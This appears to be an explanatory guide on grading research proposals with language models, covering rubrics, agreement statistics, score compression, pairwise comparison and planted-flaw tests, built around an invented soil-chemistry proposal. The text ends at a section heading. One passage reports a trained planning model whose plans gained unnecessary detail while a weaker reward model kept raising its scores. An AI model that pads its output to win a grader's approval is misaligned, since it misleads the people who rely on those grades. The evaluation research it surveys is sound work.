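# Grading Research Proposals with Language Models: What the Grades Detect and What They Miss

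## What a proposal grade measures and how it can be checked

A research proposal describes research that has not been done yet and argues that it would be worth the money. It sets out a question, a method, a team, a timetable and a cost. Funders usually send each proposal to a few expert reviewers in its field, and then to a panel that compares and ranks the proposals. Funders, research programmes and applicants now also use large language models for part of this work. For example, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses language models to pick out applications with little chance of success, with a quick human review to catch mistakes. A grader is a model together with its instructions, input documents and rubric (the written criteria and score descriptions), and it returns scores, comments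 or both.

Much of the pressure comes from the number of applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in the UK, counted 16,355 applications in 2017-18 and 29,927 in 2024-25 (UKRI, 2025). Awards rose only from 5,522 to 5,667, and the share of assessed applications that won money fell from 36% to 19%. Not all of these applications were for university science, since Innovate UK, the arm that funds business innovation, accounted for 53% of them in 2024-25. In a revised series that leaves out ineligible business bids and programmes run for other bodies, UKRI counted 24,172 applications in 2025-26, 35% more than in 2019-20, but only 3,567 awards, partly because it chose to commit less money up front. Applications have also risen outside the UK. The Research on Research Institute's (RoRI's) *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that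 applications to 12 funders in six countries grew by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Fewer of the new applications are plainly weak. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), 5% of bids for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships missed the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. The analysts behind these figures suspect that generative AI contributed to these changes but say they cannot yet determine how much.

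### One proposal, three grades

In an invented proposal, a soil chemist asks for £240,000 over two years to test whether spreading crushed basalt on grazed pasture lowers the soil's emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. She will treat six plots on one farm, leave six others untreated, and sample the gas above all twelve once a month for 24 months. A doctoral student will run the samples through a new instrument, the largest item in the budget, and analyse the results in months 20 to 24. She writes that nobody has measured the effect on grazed land. A grader using a scale from 1 (poor) to 6 (excellent) gives the proposal 5 for clarity, 4 for completeness and 5 for novelty.

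The grades share a scale but have to be checked in different ways. A funder could check the clarity grade by asking another soil scientist to read the proposal and describe the experiment. The completeness grade can be checked against the proposal itself, which has the last samples arriving in the month the analysis should end and never explains why twelve plots are enough. A 4 without comments doesn't show whether the grader noticed either problem. The 5 for novelty may only repeat the applicant's own claim, and the proposal alone wouldn't reveal whether another group had published the same experiment last year.

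None of the grades measures whether basalt will cut emissions or whether finding out is worth £240,000, which is what the funder most wants to know.

### Judging research that has no results yet

A reviewer of a finished paper can check whether its data support the conclusion, though people may still disagree about how important the paper is. Proposal reviewers judge work that has not yet been done, as Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. They have to assess value for money, feasibility over several years and benefit to the country from documents ranging from budgets to impact statements, and they usually know who the applicants are.

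For Thelwall and colleagues, scoring a proposal partly means estimating how likely the research is to succeed and how valuable that success would be. A crude way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them. A project with an 80% chance of a result worth 2 units and a project with a 20% chance of a result worth 8 units would both score 1.6. A cautious reviewer will prefer the first and an adventurous reviewer the second, without either being wrong about the facts. An overall score doesn't show which of these attitudes produced it.

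Rubrics tend to mix such forecasts with questions about the text. One line of the UKRI criteria that Thelwall and colleagues gave to their models covers both whether the approach is feasible and whether it "comprehensively identifies any risks to delivery". Anyone can check the list of risks by reading it, but judging feasibility requires a prediction. A grader may well judge a project feasible because its section on risk is tidy.

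A proposal's feasibility also depends partly on past funding. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One wants to study them in a language with few speakers and has no dataset, agreed measure of success or industry partner. The other proposes to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but it is more feasible largely because earlier funders paid for what it needs. A grader that scores feasibility accurately will reproduce that advantage, so its score is a poor guide to which question is more worth answering.

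### Clarity, completeness and novelty

A proposal is clear if the intended expert reader can tell what the team will do, and why, without guessing. Clarity therefore depends on the reader as well as the document, and the same page can be clear to a soil chemist but opaque to an ecologist. The "without guessing" condition is hard for a language model to apply, because it can often work out an undefined abbreviation from context and read on where a human would stop. Many graders use a looser definition. The judging instructions in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) define clarity as how "well-articulated and easy to understand" an idea is. Under that definition, a fluent proposal could earn a high mark without stating how many field plots there are. Polish (fluent wording, tidy structure and a confident tone) helps a reader, but it is distinct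 from clarity.

A proposal is complete if everything it needs is present, adequate and consistent across sections. Presence is the easiest of these to check, because it can be done with a list. *FundingClaw* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write applications to China's national science foundation, scores them with 78 yes-or-no items. The list was too long for its human judges, so the study condensed it to six broad dimensions scored from 1 to 5, with questions such as whether the methods have "sufficient detail". These questions require more judgment than the yes-or-no items. Consistency can also be checked within the document, by comparing the timetable with the budget and the work plan. Checking adequacy requires information from outside the document. Whether twelve plots are enough depends on how much emissions vary between neighbouring plots, which earlier measurements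 may show, and on how large the effect of basalt is, which the project itself would measure.

Novelty is whether the question or method differs in substance from what others have already done. A proposal's text cannot establish novelty, so a grader has to check the claim against the literature. One earlier paper with the same experiment refutes the claim, but a search that finds nothing only makes it more likely, since the earlier work may be in another language, under another name or unpublished. A grader who judges from the text alone may mistake unfamiliar phrasing for an original idea, as Bao, Wu and colleagues warn in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026).

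Published rubrics define novelty differently. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), a research question earns up to three points each for going beyond the background text it comes with, for addressing a gap in that text, and for not being the obvious next step. All three scores therefore depend on which background text was supplied. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) uses a single scale from 1 to 5. The lowest score means that prior work already contains every key aspect of the proposal, which a literature search can check. The highest means that the proposal "opens a new research direction", which is a forecast about what other scientists will do. FundingClaw's human judges had to say whether the novelty was identifiable "at a glance", which is closer to judging how clearly the applicant presented it. Three graders, each using a different one of these rubrics,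 could agree on every fact about the basalt proposal and still give it three different novelty scores.

| Criterion | What would settle the question | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | An expert from the intended audience describes the plan back correctly | In the document, with a reader |
| Completeness | A list of required items, a comparison between sections, and a check of quantities and costs | Mostly in the document; for adequacy, partly in the literature and the future |
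| Novelty | A search for earlier work that asks the same question or uses the same method | In the literature, published or not |
| Feasibility and promise | Doing the research | In the future |

### Why no correct score exists

Experts often disagree sharply on the merits of a proposal, so their verdict cannot simply serve as the right answer. Thelwall and colleagues give reasons for this disagreement that more careful reading would not remove. In a field with competing schools of thought, the score may depend on whether the proposal fits the reviewer's own beliefs. Reviewers also tend to be harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so a proposal tends to score higher when no specialist reads it.

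Researchers who test language models as judges usually handle such disagreement by merging several human ratings of each item into one "gold label". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this goes wrong when more than one rating is reasonable. They distinguish three causes of differing ratings: real differences in how people read the task, slips of attention, and being made to choose one option when they would have accepted two. Suppose two reviewers both think either 4 or 5 would be fair for the basalt proposal, but the form allows only one number. If one habitually rounds up and the other rounds down, the record will show a disagreement that doesn't exist, and a grader that rounds up will seem to agree with only one of them.

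Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate online comments for toxicity. The model they chose with the usual validation method performed as much as 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several acceptable answers. Toxicity is a simpler property than scientific promise, so there is little reason to expect proposals to be easier.

### Three substitutes

Because proposals have no correct score, people who test graders most often compare them with the scores or decisions of human experts on the same proposals. The measures that UKRI is adopting from October 2026 include a trial of this kind, which will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the actual decisions. Human scores are useful because they cover everything an expert weighs, including promise. They can show whether a grader ranks proposals in roughly the same order as experts,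 but not whether that order is right. A grader can do well on this test by sharing the reviewers' prejudices and lose marks for finding an error they all missed.

Human scores reflect the raters' tastes. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own papers. Willingness to adopt an idea depended much more on how probable it seemed (a coefficient of 0.31) than on how novel it was (0.12), and the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. A grader tuned to match such ratings would presumably learn the same caution, which funders may want but should know about.

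Testers can also create a known right answer by planting a flaw, which means deliberately putting a defect into a proposal to see whether the grader reports it. Thorne and colleagues took six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of UKRI's research councils, and devised 42 alterations, each meant only to make the proposal worse, such as inflating a budget, removing a key member of the team or deleting the explanation of an acronym. They then checked whether the grader's comments criticised the defect or an obvious consequence of it, and whether the score fell. For the basalt proposal, a tester might delete the untreated plots. Any competent reviewer should object to that, so the tester can check the grader without knowing what score the proposal deserved.

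This method yields a lot of information from a few confidential documents, and it isolates cause and effect because the two versions differ in only one respect. But it measures something narrow, since a grader can catch every planted flaw and still be unable to tell which of two sound proposals is better. A grader can also score well by criticizing everything, unless the tester counts its criticisms of the unaltered version. How realistic the flaws are depends on the people who invent them. Thorne and colleagues regard some of theirs as plausible mistakes and others as stress tests.

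The last of the three substitutes is the research's later outcome, and it is the only one that bears directly on promise. But most rejected proposals have no outcome, so the comparison covers only projects that a panel already liked. Outcomes also depend on luck. Thelwall and colleagues give the case of a vaccine project that ends because of unexpected side effects, where a low mark in hindsight would be unfair to a reasonable idea. The grant itself also affects what follows. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch early-career researchers who had nearly identical review scores but fell on either side of a funding threshold. Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Anyone who measured quality by later funding would conclude that the panel had spotted a difference that its decision had mostly created.

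Outcomes also take years to measure. UKRI collects outputs for at least five years after an award ends and treats recent figures as provisional, so a full test of today's graders on today's proposals would finish in the 2030s. Testing on old proposals is faster, but the published results may be in a model's training data, so its grades may reflect those results rather than the proposal itself.

### Putting numbers on agreement

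Most tests of graders report how closely two sets of scores agree, such as those from reviewers and a grader. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the proposals in each set rather than the scores themselves. It runs from -1 (reversed order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical order).

| Proposal | Reviewers' mean score | Reviewers' rank | Grader's score | Grader's rank | Difference in rank | Difference squared |
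|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 1 | 4.9 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 4.7 | 2 | 5.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 5 | -2 | 4 |
| D | 3.7 | 4 | 4.8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n proposals and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ or rho, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

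The grader's scores all fall between 4.6 and 5.2, while the reviewers' range from 2.7 to 5.3. Language models commonly bunch their scores near the upper part of the scale, which is called score compression. Thelwall and colleagues use rank correlation because the order of the scores may still be informative even though the raw scores are wrong.

A correlation of 0.6 can mislead in two ways. Five proposals have 120 possible orders, and 21 of them would give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so a grader that ordered the proposals at random would do this well about one time in six. The correlation also averages over the whole list, so it can hide a mistake about a single proposal. If the funder wanted only to drop the weakest proposal, this grader would drop C, which the reviewers placed in the middle.

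A grader's correlation with human scores also depends on whether it is compared with one reviewer or the average of several. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts score 50 AI-written proposals and found a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, of 0.56 between them. Its three best language-model judges, from a field that included Qwen3.6-27B and Claude-4.8, correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of the two experts, and the study calls these levels comparable. But an average is less noisy than either expert's scores, so a third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agree with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.63. The models fall a little short of that, though with 50 proposals the gap could easily be chance.

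Pairwise accuracy is easier to picture. It is the share of all possible pairs of proposals in which the grader prefers the one that the reviewers preferred. The five proposals in the table make ten pairs. The grader gets seven right and three wrong (A against B, C against D, C against E), so its pairwise accuracy is 70%, where coin-tossing would give 50%. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, or (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 here. When there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + tau)/2, and Thelwall and colleagues use this formula to convert their results. For Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model that runs offline, tau was between 0.15 and 0.22 across four funding calls, so it would pick the reviewers' favourite from a pair between 57% and 61% of the time.

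The ceiling on agreement between a grader and a human reviewer is well below 100%, because reviewers often disagree with each other. Bao and colleagues studied submissions to 46 academic conferences and found that one reviewer's preference matched another's in 61% of pairs. Testers also need a rule for ties. If a grader gives both proposals a 5, it has expressed no preference, and testers may count the tie as an error, count it as half a success, or exclude it.

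All of these compare the grader with something outside it. The intra-class correlation, or ICC, asks whether the grader agrees with itself. Language models involve some randomness, and the same proposal may get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. The version that Thorne and colleagues use treats each score as a sum of parts, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out as

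score = overall average + effect of the proposal + effect of the rater + leftover error

where each run of the grader counts as a rater. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the proposals:

ICC = V(proposals) / (V(proposals) + V(runs) + V(error))

with V standing for variance, the usual measure of spread. When Thorne and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small offline model, review each proposal in a single pass, the variance between proposals (counting altered copies separately) was 0.13 and the variance between repeated reviews of the same text was 0.80. The ICC is 0.13/0.93, or 0.14. Roughly six-sevenths of the variation in its scores was noise. By a common convention, anything under 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good.

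The ICC depends on the set of proposals as well as on the grader. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain*, which uses the ICC for brain scans, notes that choosing more varied participants raises it even if the measurement is no more precise. A grader will therefore look more consistent on a mixed set of applications than on a shortlist of good ones. Some versions of the ICC measure whether the scores are the same each time, while others ignore a shift that affects every proposal equally. When the second kind is higher, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, take it as a sign of systematic error. For instance, one wording of the instructions might add half a point to every score. This wouldn't change the ranking if every proposal got the same wording, but it could move dozens of applications over a fixed threshold.

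A high ICC means only that the scores are repeatable. A grader that scored proposals by their word count would reach a perfect 1.

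## Building the grader: instructions, scale and repeated scoring

Two funders could run the same model on the same proposals and get different rankings, because the scores depend on the text the model receives, the wording of the rubric and the number of times each proposal is scored. A funder can test most of these choices on old applications before relying on them.

### Which parts of the proposal to supply

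The grader needs the whole proposal to judge completeness, since it can't compare a timetable with a budget unless it has both. The case for giving it the full text is weaker for an overall ranking. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several mid-sized offline models score 142 fellowship proposals submitted to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. The models matched the reviewers' ranking about as well from the title and summary as from the full text, and Sandström and Thelwall describe the scores as pattern-based guesses. A grader that ranks the basalt proposal equally well without its methods section presumably makes little use of that section.

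Having another model summarize the text is a poor way to shorten the grader's input. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, graded 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Scores based on the authors' abstracts had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.18 for scores based on model-written summaries of the full papers.

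A rubric can also include criteria for material the grader hasn't received. Thelwall and colleagues could obtain only the vision and approach sections of their 2,267 UKRI applications, but they retained the criteria on the team, ethics and costs so the task would stay close to the reviewers'. In live use, such a grader might guess at the costs or report that the applicant left them out, so comments about missing sections are worth checking against the original file. Converting files to text can also introduce errors or omit content. Sandström and Thelwall's text-recognition software made many errors in chemical formulae, which they corrected by hand, and they left out figures. If the soil chemist had drawn her timetable as a chart, a text-only grader would have missed it.

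The grading prompt should not include earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which some grading requests included an invented earlier score, drawn at random from values below 3.99 on a scale of 0 to 5. It concludes that prior scores make the new grade less independent. A funder that grades a resubmitted proposal should first remove last year's marks.

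### Wording the rubric and the scale

A rubric has to define the difference between one score and the next. On the UKRI scale, a 5 allows "very minor weaknesses" and a 4 allows "minor weaknesses", which gives a grader little to go on. The Swedish scale for methods is more concrete. A 1 means the material or method is not fully appropriate, and a 2 means the method is conventional but fit for purpose. An applicant could dispute a 1 by pointing to the proposal. But a model may not apply even concrete descriptions. Sandström and Thelwall note that language models tend to give high scores instead of following the descriptions closely.

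The amount of detail in the instructions also affects the scores. Thelwall and colleagues used a short set of instructions that only named the criteria and a long set that explained them. Gemma 3 27B gave higher scores with the long set in all four funding calls, by 0.21 to 0.41 points. A funder that changes its rubric partway through a round will have to regrade the earlier proposals.

Allowing fractional scores can help a grader separate proposals, but this depends on the model. Thelwall (2025), in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, tested 58 wordings of a prompt for scoring 2,780 health and life science articles from 1 to 4. In one whole-number run, Gemma 3 27B gave 2,643 of them a 3. When the instructions allowed "a value between", Gemma used at least 14 different scores, and the average rank correlation with Thelwall's own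 scores rose from 0.35 to 0.38. With ChatGPT 4.1-mini, fractional scores made the ranking worse. The wordings that worked best for one of these two models tended to work worst for the other, so a funder that changes its model should test its wording again. Asking Gemma for the lowest score an article might get did lower the scores, but it also made the ranking worse.

### One criterion at a time

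A grader can score all the criteria in one answer or score each in a separate request. Separate requests cost more, but they reduce the halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models mark student essays and found that separate requests roughly halved this effect. It is less clear that separate requests make the scores more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used fast, lower-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts both ways, and reached the same main conclusions.

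The halo effect makes criterion scores rise and fall together. To test for it, a funder could replace the defined terms in a proposal with unexplained abbreviations. If the grader judges each criterion separately, the clarity score should fall and the novelty score should not change. Some designs divide the grading by proposal section instead of by criterion, or among personas such as a methodologist and an ethicist.

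### Checklists for a single research goal

With a general rubric, the grader judges whether the methods are appropriate. With a checklist for the basalt question, the grader could check whether the design includes untreated plots, whether sampling covers the days after rain (when emissions may jump), and whether there are enough plots to detect the expected effect. Specific items like these are easier to mark, and general assurances are less likely to satisfy them.

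The largest experiments with such checklists come from attempts to train models to plan research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used one language model to extract a research goal and 15 requirements from a published paper, and a second to cut the list to ten. For each requirement, a grader found the part of the plan that addressed it and listed which of seven general guidelines that part violated. The guidelines cover problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. A requirement counted as met only if the grader listed no violations, and the plan's score was the share of requirements met. Goel and colleagues found that these scores were better grounded than direct ratings.

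Machine-learning experts judged that 84% of the requirements were necessary for a good plan. A small model trained with the full method met 30% of requirements, as judged by the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The figure fell to about 20% when Goel and colleagues removed either part of the rubric from training, the specific requirements or the general guidelines.

Training against the checklist also revealed gaps in it. Experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but they more often found the untrained model's plans clearer to execute and more feasible. The plans gained unnecessary detail as training went on. The weaker model that supplied the rewards kept giving higher scores, while the scores Claude 4 Sonnet gave stopped rising on some guidelines. Applicants who repeatedly revise their proposals against a funder's checklist could introduce the same problems.

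Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, found that about 31% of the requirements in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning checklists could be inferred from the research goal alone, so a plan could earn marks by paraphrasing the goal. For their own checklists, Wang and colleagues based each question on a paper's goal and background, and the requirements on its method and experiments. This cut the share to 3.7%, although the model that measured the share had also written the checklists.

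Funders can't copy this directly, because a proposal comes with no finished paper. Taking the checklist from the proposal would bring the problem back, since the grader would only be checking the proposal against itself. It would be better to write the checklist from the research question alone, before anyone opens the proposal. When Wang and colleagues trained a small planner on requirements drawn only from the question, it scored 13.2 on their test of methods, compared with 14.2 with the full mix. They also found that using a weak model to write the checklist hurt results more than using one to extract material from the papers. A funder that must use a small offline model for confidential proposals could therefore have a stronger model, or an expert, write the checklist from the question.

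### Score compression

Even with a good rubric, most language models use only a narrow part of the scale. Thelwall and colleagues report the following averages on the UKRI scale of 1 to 6. Gemma 3 27B's scores combine ten runs per proposal. EPSRC is the research council for engineering and physical sciences, and ESRC is the council for economic and social research.

| Funding call | Proposals | Reviewers: average (standard deviation) | Gemma 3 27B: average (standard deviation) |
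|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 4.37 (0.82) | 4.70 (0.29) |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 4.27 (0.81) | 4.61 (0.35) |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 4.09 (0.83) | 4.86 (0.25) |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 4.34 (0.87) | 4.73 (0.31) |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. In the first EPSRC call, it was about a third as large for the model's scores as for the reviewers'. The model's spread was narrower partly because its scores combined ten runs, which reduces random variation.

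Suppose the funder rejects everything below 4.0. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the reviewers' scores would reject about 171 of the 524 proposals and the model's about four. An individual score misleads in the same way. A 4.4 from the model looks slightly better than the reviewers' average, but it is about one standard deviation below the model's own. The funder can put the scores on the reviewers' scale with

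converted score = 4.37 + 0.82 × (model's score − 4.70) / 0.29

which turns 4.4 into 3.5. The conversion stretches random variation too, so a wobble of 0.1 between runs becomes 0.28. It leaves the order of the proposals unchanged.

Thelwall's 2025 study uses an invented example to show that scores compressed into a narrow range can still rank articles correctly. Four articles deserve scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A model scores each article five times, mostly giving 3s, and its averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. Only the second average is correct, but the ranking is perfect. Compressed scores can also be ranked when they contain only noise, so the ranking needs to be checked separately.

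### Scoring alone or comparing pairs

Pairwise comparison avoids the compressed scale by asking which of two proposals is better. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, used it on applications for time at a neutron source in Tennessee. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each round, and the Bradley-Terry model turned the wins and losses into a ranking. This model gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that

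probability that i beats j = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

so a proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times in four. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the results.

Comparing every pair among N proposals takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Ding and colleagues put the cost at $0.0046 a pair for two-page proposals, so a round of 70 proposals has 2,415 pairs and costs about $11. The 752 proposals in the second ESRC call would make 282,376 pairs. Comparing them all would cost about $1,300 at that price, and more in practice because the proposals are longer. To reduce the cost of a large round, a funder can compare only some of the pairs.

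Huang and Zhou's results suggest that single scoring with an adjusted pass mark can provide the main benefit of comparing pairs with less computation. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, score papers singly and also compare them in pairs, using the Elo system from chess to turn the comparisons into ratings. Both rankings agreed with the reviewers about equally well (0.42 for single scores and 0.41 for pairs). But 97% of the single scores fell between 6 and 8 out of 10, so with a pass mark of 6, single scoring identified only 4% of the papers that reviewers had placed below the mark, while pairwise ratings identified 66%. On a larger set of 11,513 papers, Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's pass mark to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Single scoring then made slightly better decisions than pairwise comparison, though neither was good. When they used the same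 number of requests for both methods on the smaller set, averaging five single scores raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, above the pairwise result.

Pairwise comparisons also produce errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of similarly good answers to general questions and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. One model also preferred whichever answer came first, so a funder should run each pair in both orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features changed pairwise preferences more often than they changed the order given by scoring each answer separately, and that models tended not to call a tie even when two answers were equally good. The most worrying result for a funder that wants novelty comes from *From Replication to Redesign* (2025),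 where the papers that won pairwise comparisons tended to have less novel topics and to come from a few prestigious institutions.

Scoring each proposal on its own is the better default for a long list. Comparing proposals in pairs makes more sense near the funding line, where ties matter most. Comparing every pair among twenty proposals, in both orders, takes only 380 requests.

### How many runs to average, and in how many wordings

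If a grader gives a proposal four scores of 4 and one of 5, the average is 4.2. Thelwall and colleagues take this to mean that the proposal may be slightly better than a 4, which a single run would probably have missed. Averaging also reduces random variation. With k independent runs, the ICC of the averaged scores is

V(proposals) / (V(proposals) + V(noise)/k)

For GPT-OSS-20B, whose single reviews had an ICC of only 0.14, this gives 0.45 for five runs and 0.62 for ten. Passing 0.75 would take 19 runs.

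Other graders are much more consistent. The essay markers in Sunkavalli's study reached 0.80 on a similar measure with one or two runs. Thelwall found that rerunning the same instruction to give a whole-number score changed Gemma 3 27B's score for only about 1% to 5% of articles, so ten runs provided little more information than one. A funder should score a small sample of proposals about ten times before deciding how many runs to pay for.

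When repeated runs barely differ, changing the wording can reveal differences that repetition doesn't. Thelwall and colleagues used five versions of each request, beginning with verbs such as "assess", "judge" and "critically evaluate". In Thelwall's 2025 study, ten Gemma scores from mixed wordings usually ranked articles better than ten from one wording, but the gain was small, with the correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.37 in one typical set. The gains looked much larger for other models, such as a rise from 0.19 to 0.45 for Llama 4 Scout, but there Thelwall compared an average of 58 runs with single runs, so the extra runs may explain much of the improvement. Mixing wordings also protects a funder that can't know which wording is best.

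### Errors that every run shares

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the errors that differ from run to run. If a grader always accepts a soil chemist's claim that nobody has measured the effect on grazed land, a hundred runs will produce a stable novelty score based on that claim, even if the claim is false.

Adding other models has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the cases where Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was most confidently wrong. In those cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors. On criteria with graded levels, the models agreed with each other more than with the human raters, though some of this may reflect rating habits not written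 into the rubric.

A constant difference in severity is easier to correct. In Sunkavalli's study, models that agreed about equally well with human markers differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in their average scores, and switching to a newer version of a model moved scores by up to 133 points. Calibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays was enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove. A funder can calibrate on old applications in the same way, and should use one version of the model for the whole round.

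### Reasons before the score

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation written after the score can't affect the score and may only justify it. Thelwall and colleagues therefore asked for a written assessment before the score, and Ding and colleagues asked for a summary of both proposals, a comparison and the reasoning before the winner. Neither group tested the reverse order. The most direct evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, whose offline graders were too lenient until the instructions told them to list a plan's weaknesses first, which also brought their scores closer to those of Claude 4 Sonnet.

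A funder needs the model's reasons to check a grade. For example, a comment that describes a serious flaw next to a score of 5 suggests that the score doesn't depend on the comment. Reasons do take longer to generate, and scores can be informative without them, as they were when Thelwall (2025) asked only for a number.

### A scoring sheet for one proposal

Suppose the basalt proposal is one of 40 in a round. The grader scores each criterion in a separate request, gives its reasons before the score and may use half points. It grades each proposal five times, with differently worded instructions each time, and uses the same five versions for all 40 proposals. These results are invented.

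| Criterion | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation | Rank out of 40 | Best and worst rank from a single wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5, 5, 4.5, 5, 5 | 4.9 | 0.22 | 12 | 9 to 20 |
| Completeness | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.35 | 31 | 24 to 35 |
| Novelty | 5, 4, 5, 4.5, 5 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 14 | 6 to 30 |

The completeness score of 4.0 means "very good" on the UKRI scale, but 30 proposals scored higher. An overall average of 4.5 would hide this. The novelty rank is too unstable to use, since one wording puts the proposal 6th and another puts it 30th. The sheet should also record the model's version and the exact wordings, so that someone can repeat the grading if the applicant complains.

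The grading sheet should also show how many runs raised each objection. For example, four of the five completeness runs might flag the unexplained number of plots, while only one flags the timetable clash between sampling and analysis. A sheet that kept only the objections raised by most runs would omit the clash, although anyone can confirm it by looking at the work plan.

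## Grading completeness and clarity: which planted flaws a model notices

Completeness needs separate checks for missing items, inadequate items, and items that contradict another section, because a grader may notice the first kind of flaw but miss the others. Clarity needs its own check because a grader may never report that a passage was unclear.

### Presence, adequacy and consistency

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) runs a small grant programme for new ideas in health professions education, which receives 25 to 30 full proposals a year. In 2025 the programme used a language model for routine early checks on things like word count and timeline. UCSF's *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* (2026) reports that the model agreed with a human check on 23 of 27 proposals (85%). With so few proposals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere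 from about 67% to 94%, and the human may have been wrong in some of the four disagreements. Ordinary software counts words correctly every time, so that check doesn't need a language model.

Presence is harder to check when an item has several parts. Clinical trial protocols, like proposals, describe research before it starts, and researchers have long used checklists to judge them. Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, point out that one checklist item covers both care after the trial and compensation for people the trial harms. A protocol that mentions only the care would pass a yes-or-no check on that item. They therefore turned 83 checklist items into 119 narrower questions and had GPT-5 answer them from passages picked out by a specialised model. GPT-5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.82, and it rose to 0.89 when experts picked the passages.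 In a small test with ten questions and five pairs of articles, GPT-5 scored only 0.48 when it had to answer from the full text. Finding the right passage seems to be much of the difficulty.

Adequacy takes more judgment. If the soil chemist writes that a colleague will advise her on statistics, a lenient grader might count this as support for her choice of twelve plots, although the proposal contains no calculation. In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) found similar leniency on real applications. Their system split a funder's rubric into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities, and a model from the Qwen family applied them to 35 applications from nonprofit organisations. When a section or attachment was absent, the system flagged this to stop the model from guessing the contents. The model still gave some applicants more credit for their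 intentions than for the evidence they submitted, and it sometimes based a conclusion on a document or partnership that was not in the text it received. It also made mistakes with budget shares, unit costs and numbers of participants, and Varapaev and colleagues suggest leaving these figures to ordinary calculation.

The easiest way to check consistency is to copy the same facts from two sections into one table. Suppose the basalt budget also pays for a field technician.

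| Item | Budget | Work plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Salary for months 1 to 24 | Tasks in months 1 to 24 | Agrees |
| Field technician | Salary for months 1 to 24 | Tasks in months 1 to 6 | 18 months of pay without any work |
| Gas instrument | Delivery in month 4 | First samples in month 1 | Three months of samples with no instrument |
| Crushed basalt | Enough for six plots | Six treated plots | Agrees |

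No single section reveals that a technician has nothing to do for 18 months, because the budget and the work plan are each adequate on their own. A language model can fill in the two middle columns, with a quotation for each entry, and a person or a spreadsheet can then compare the columns.

### Planting flaws in six real proposals

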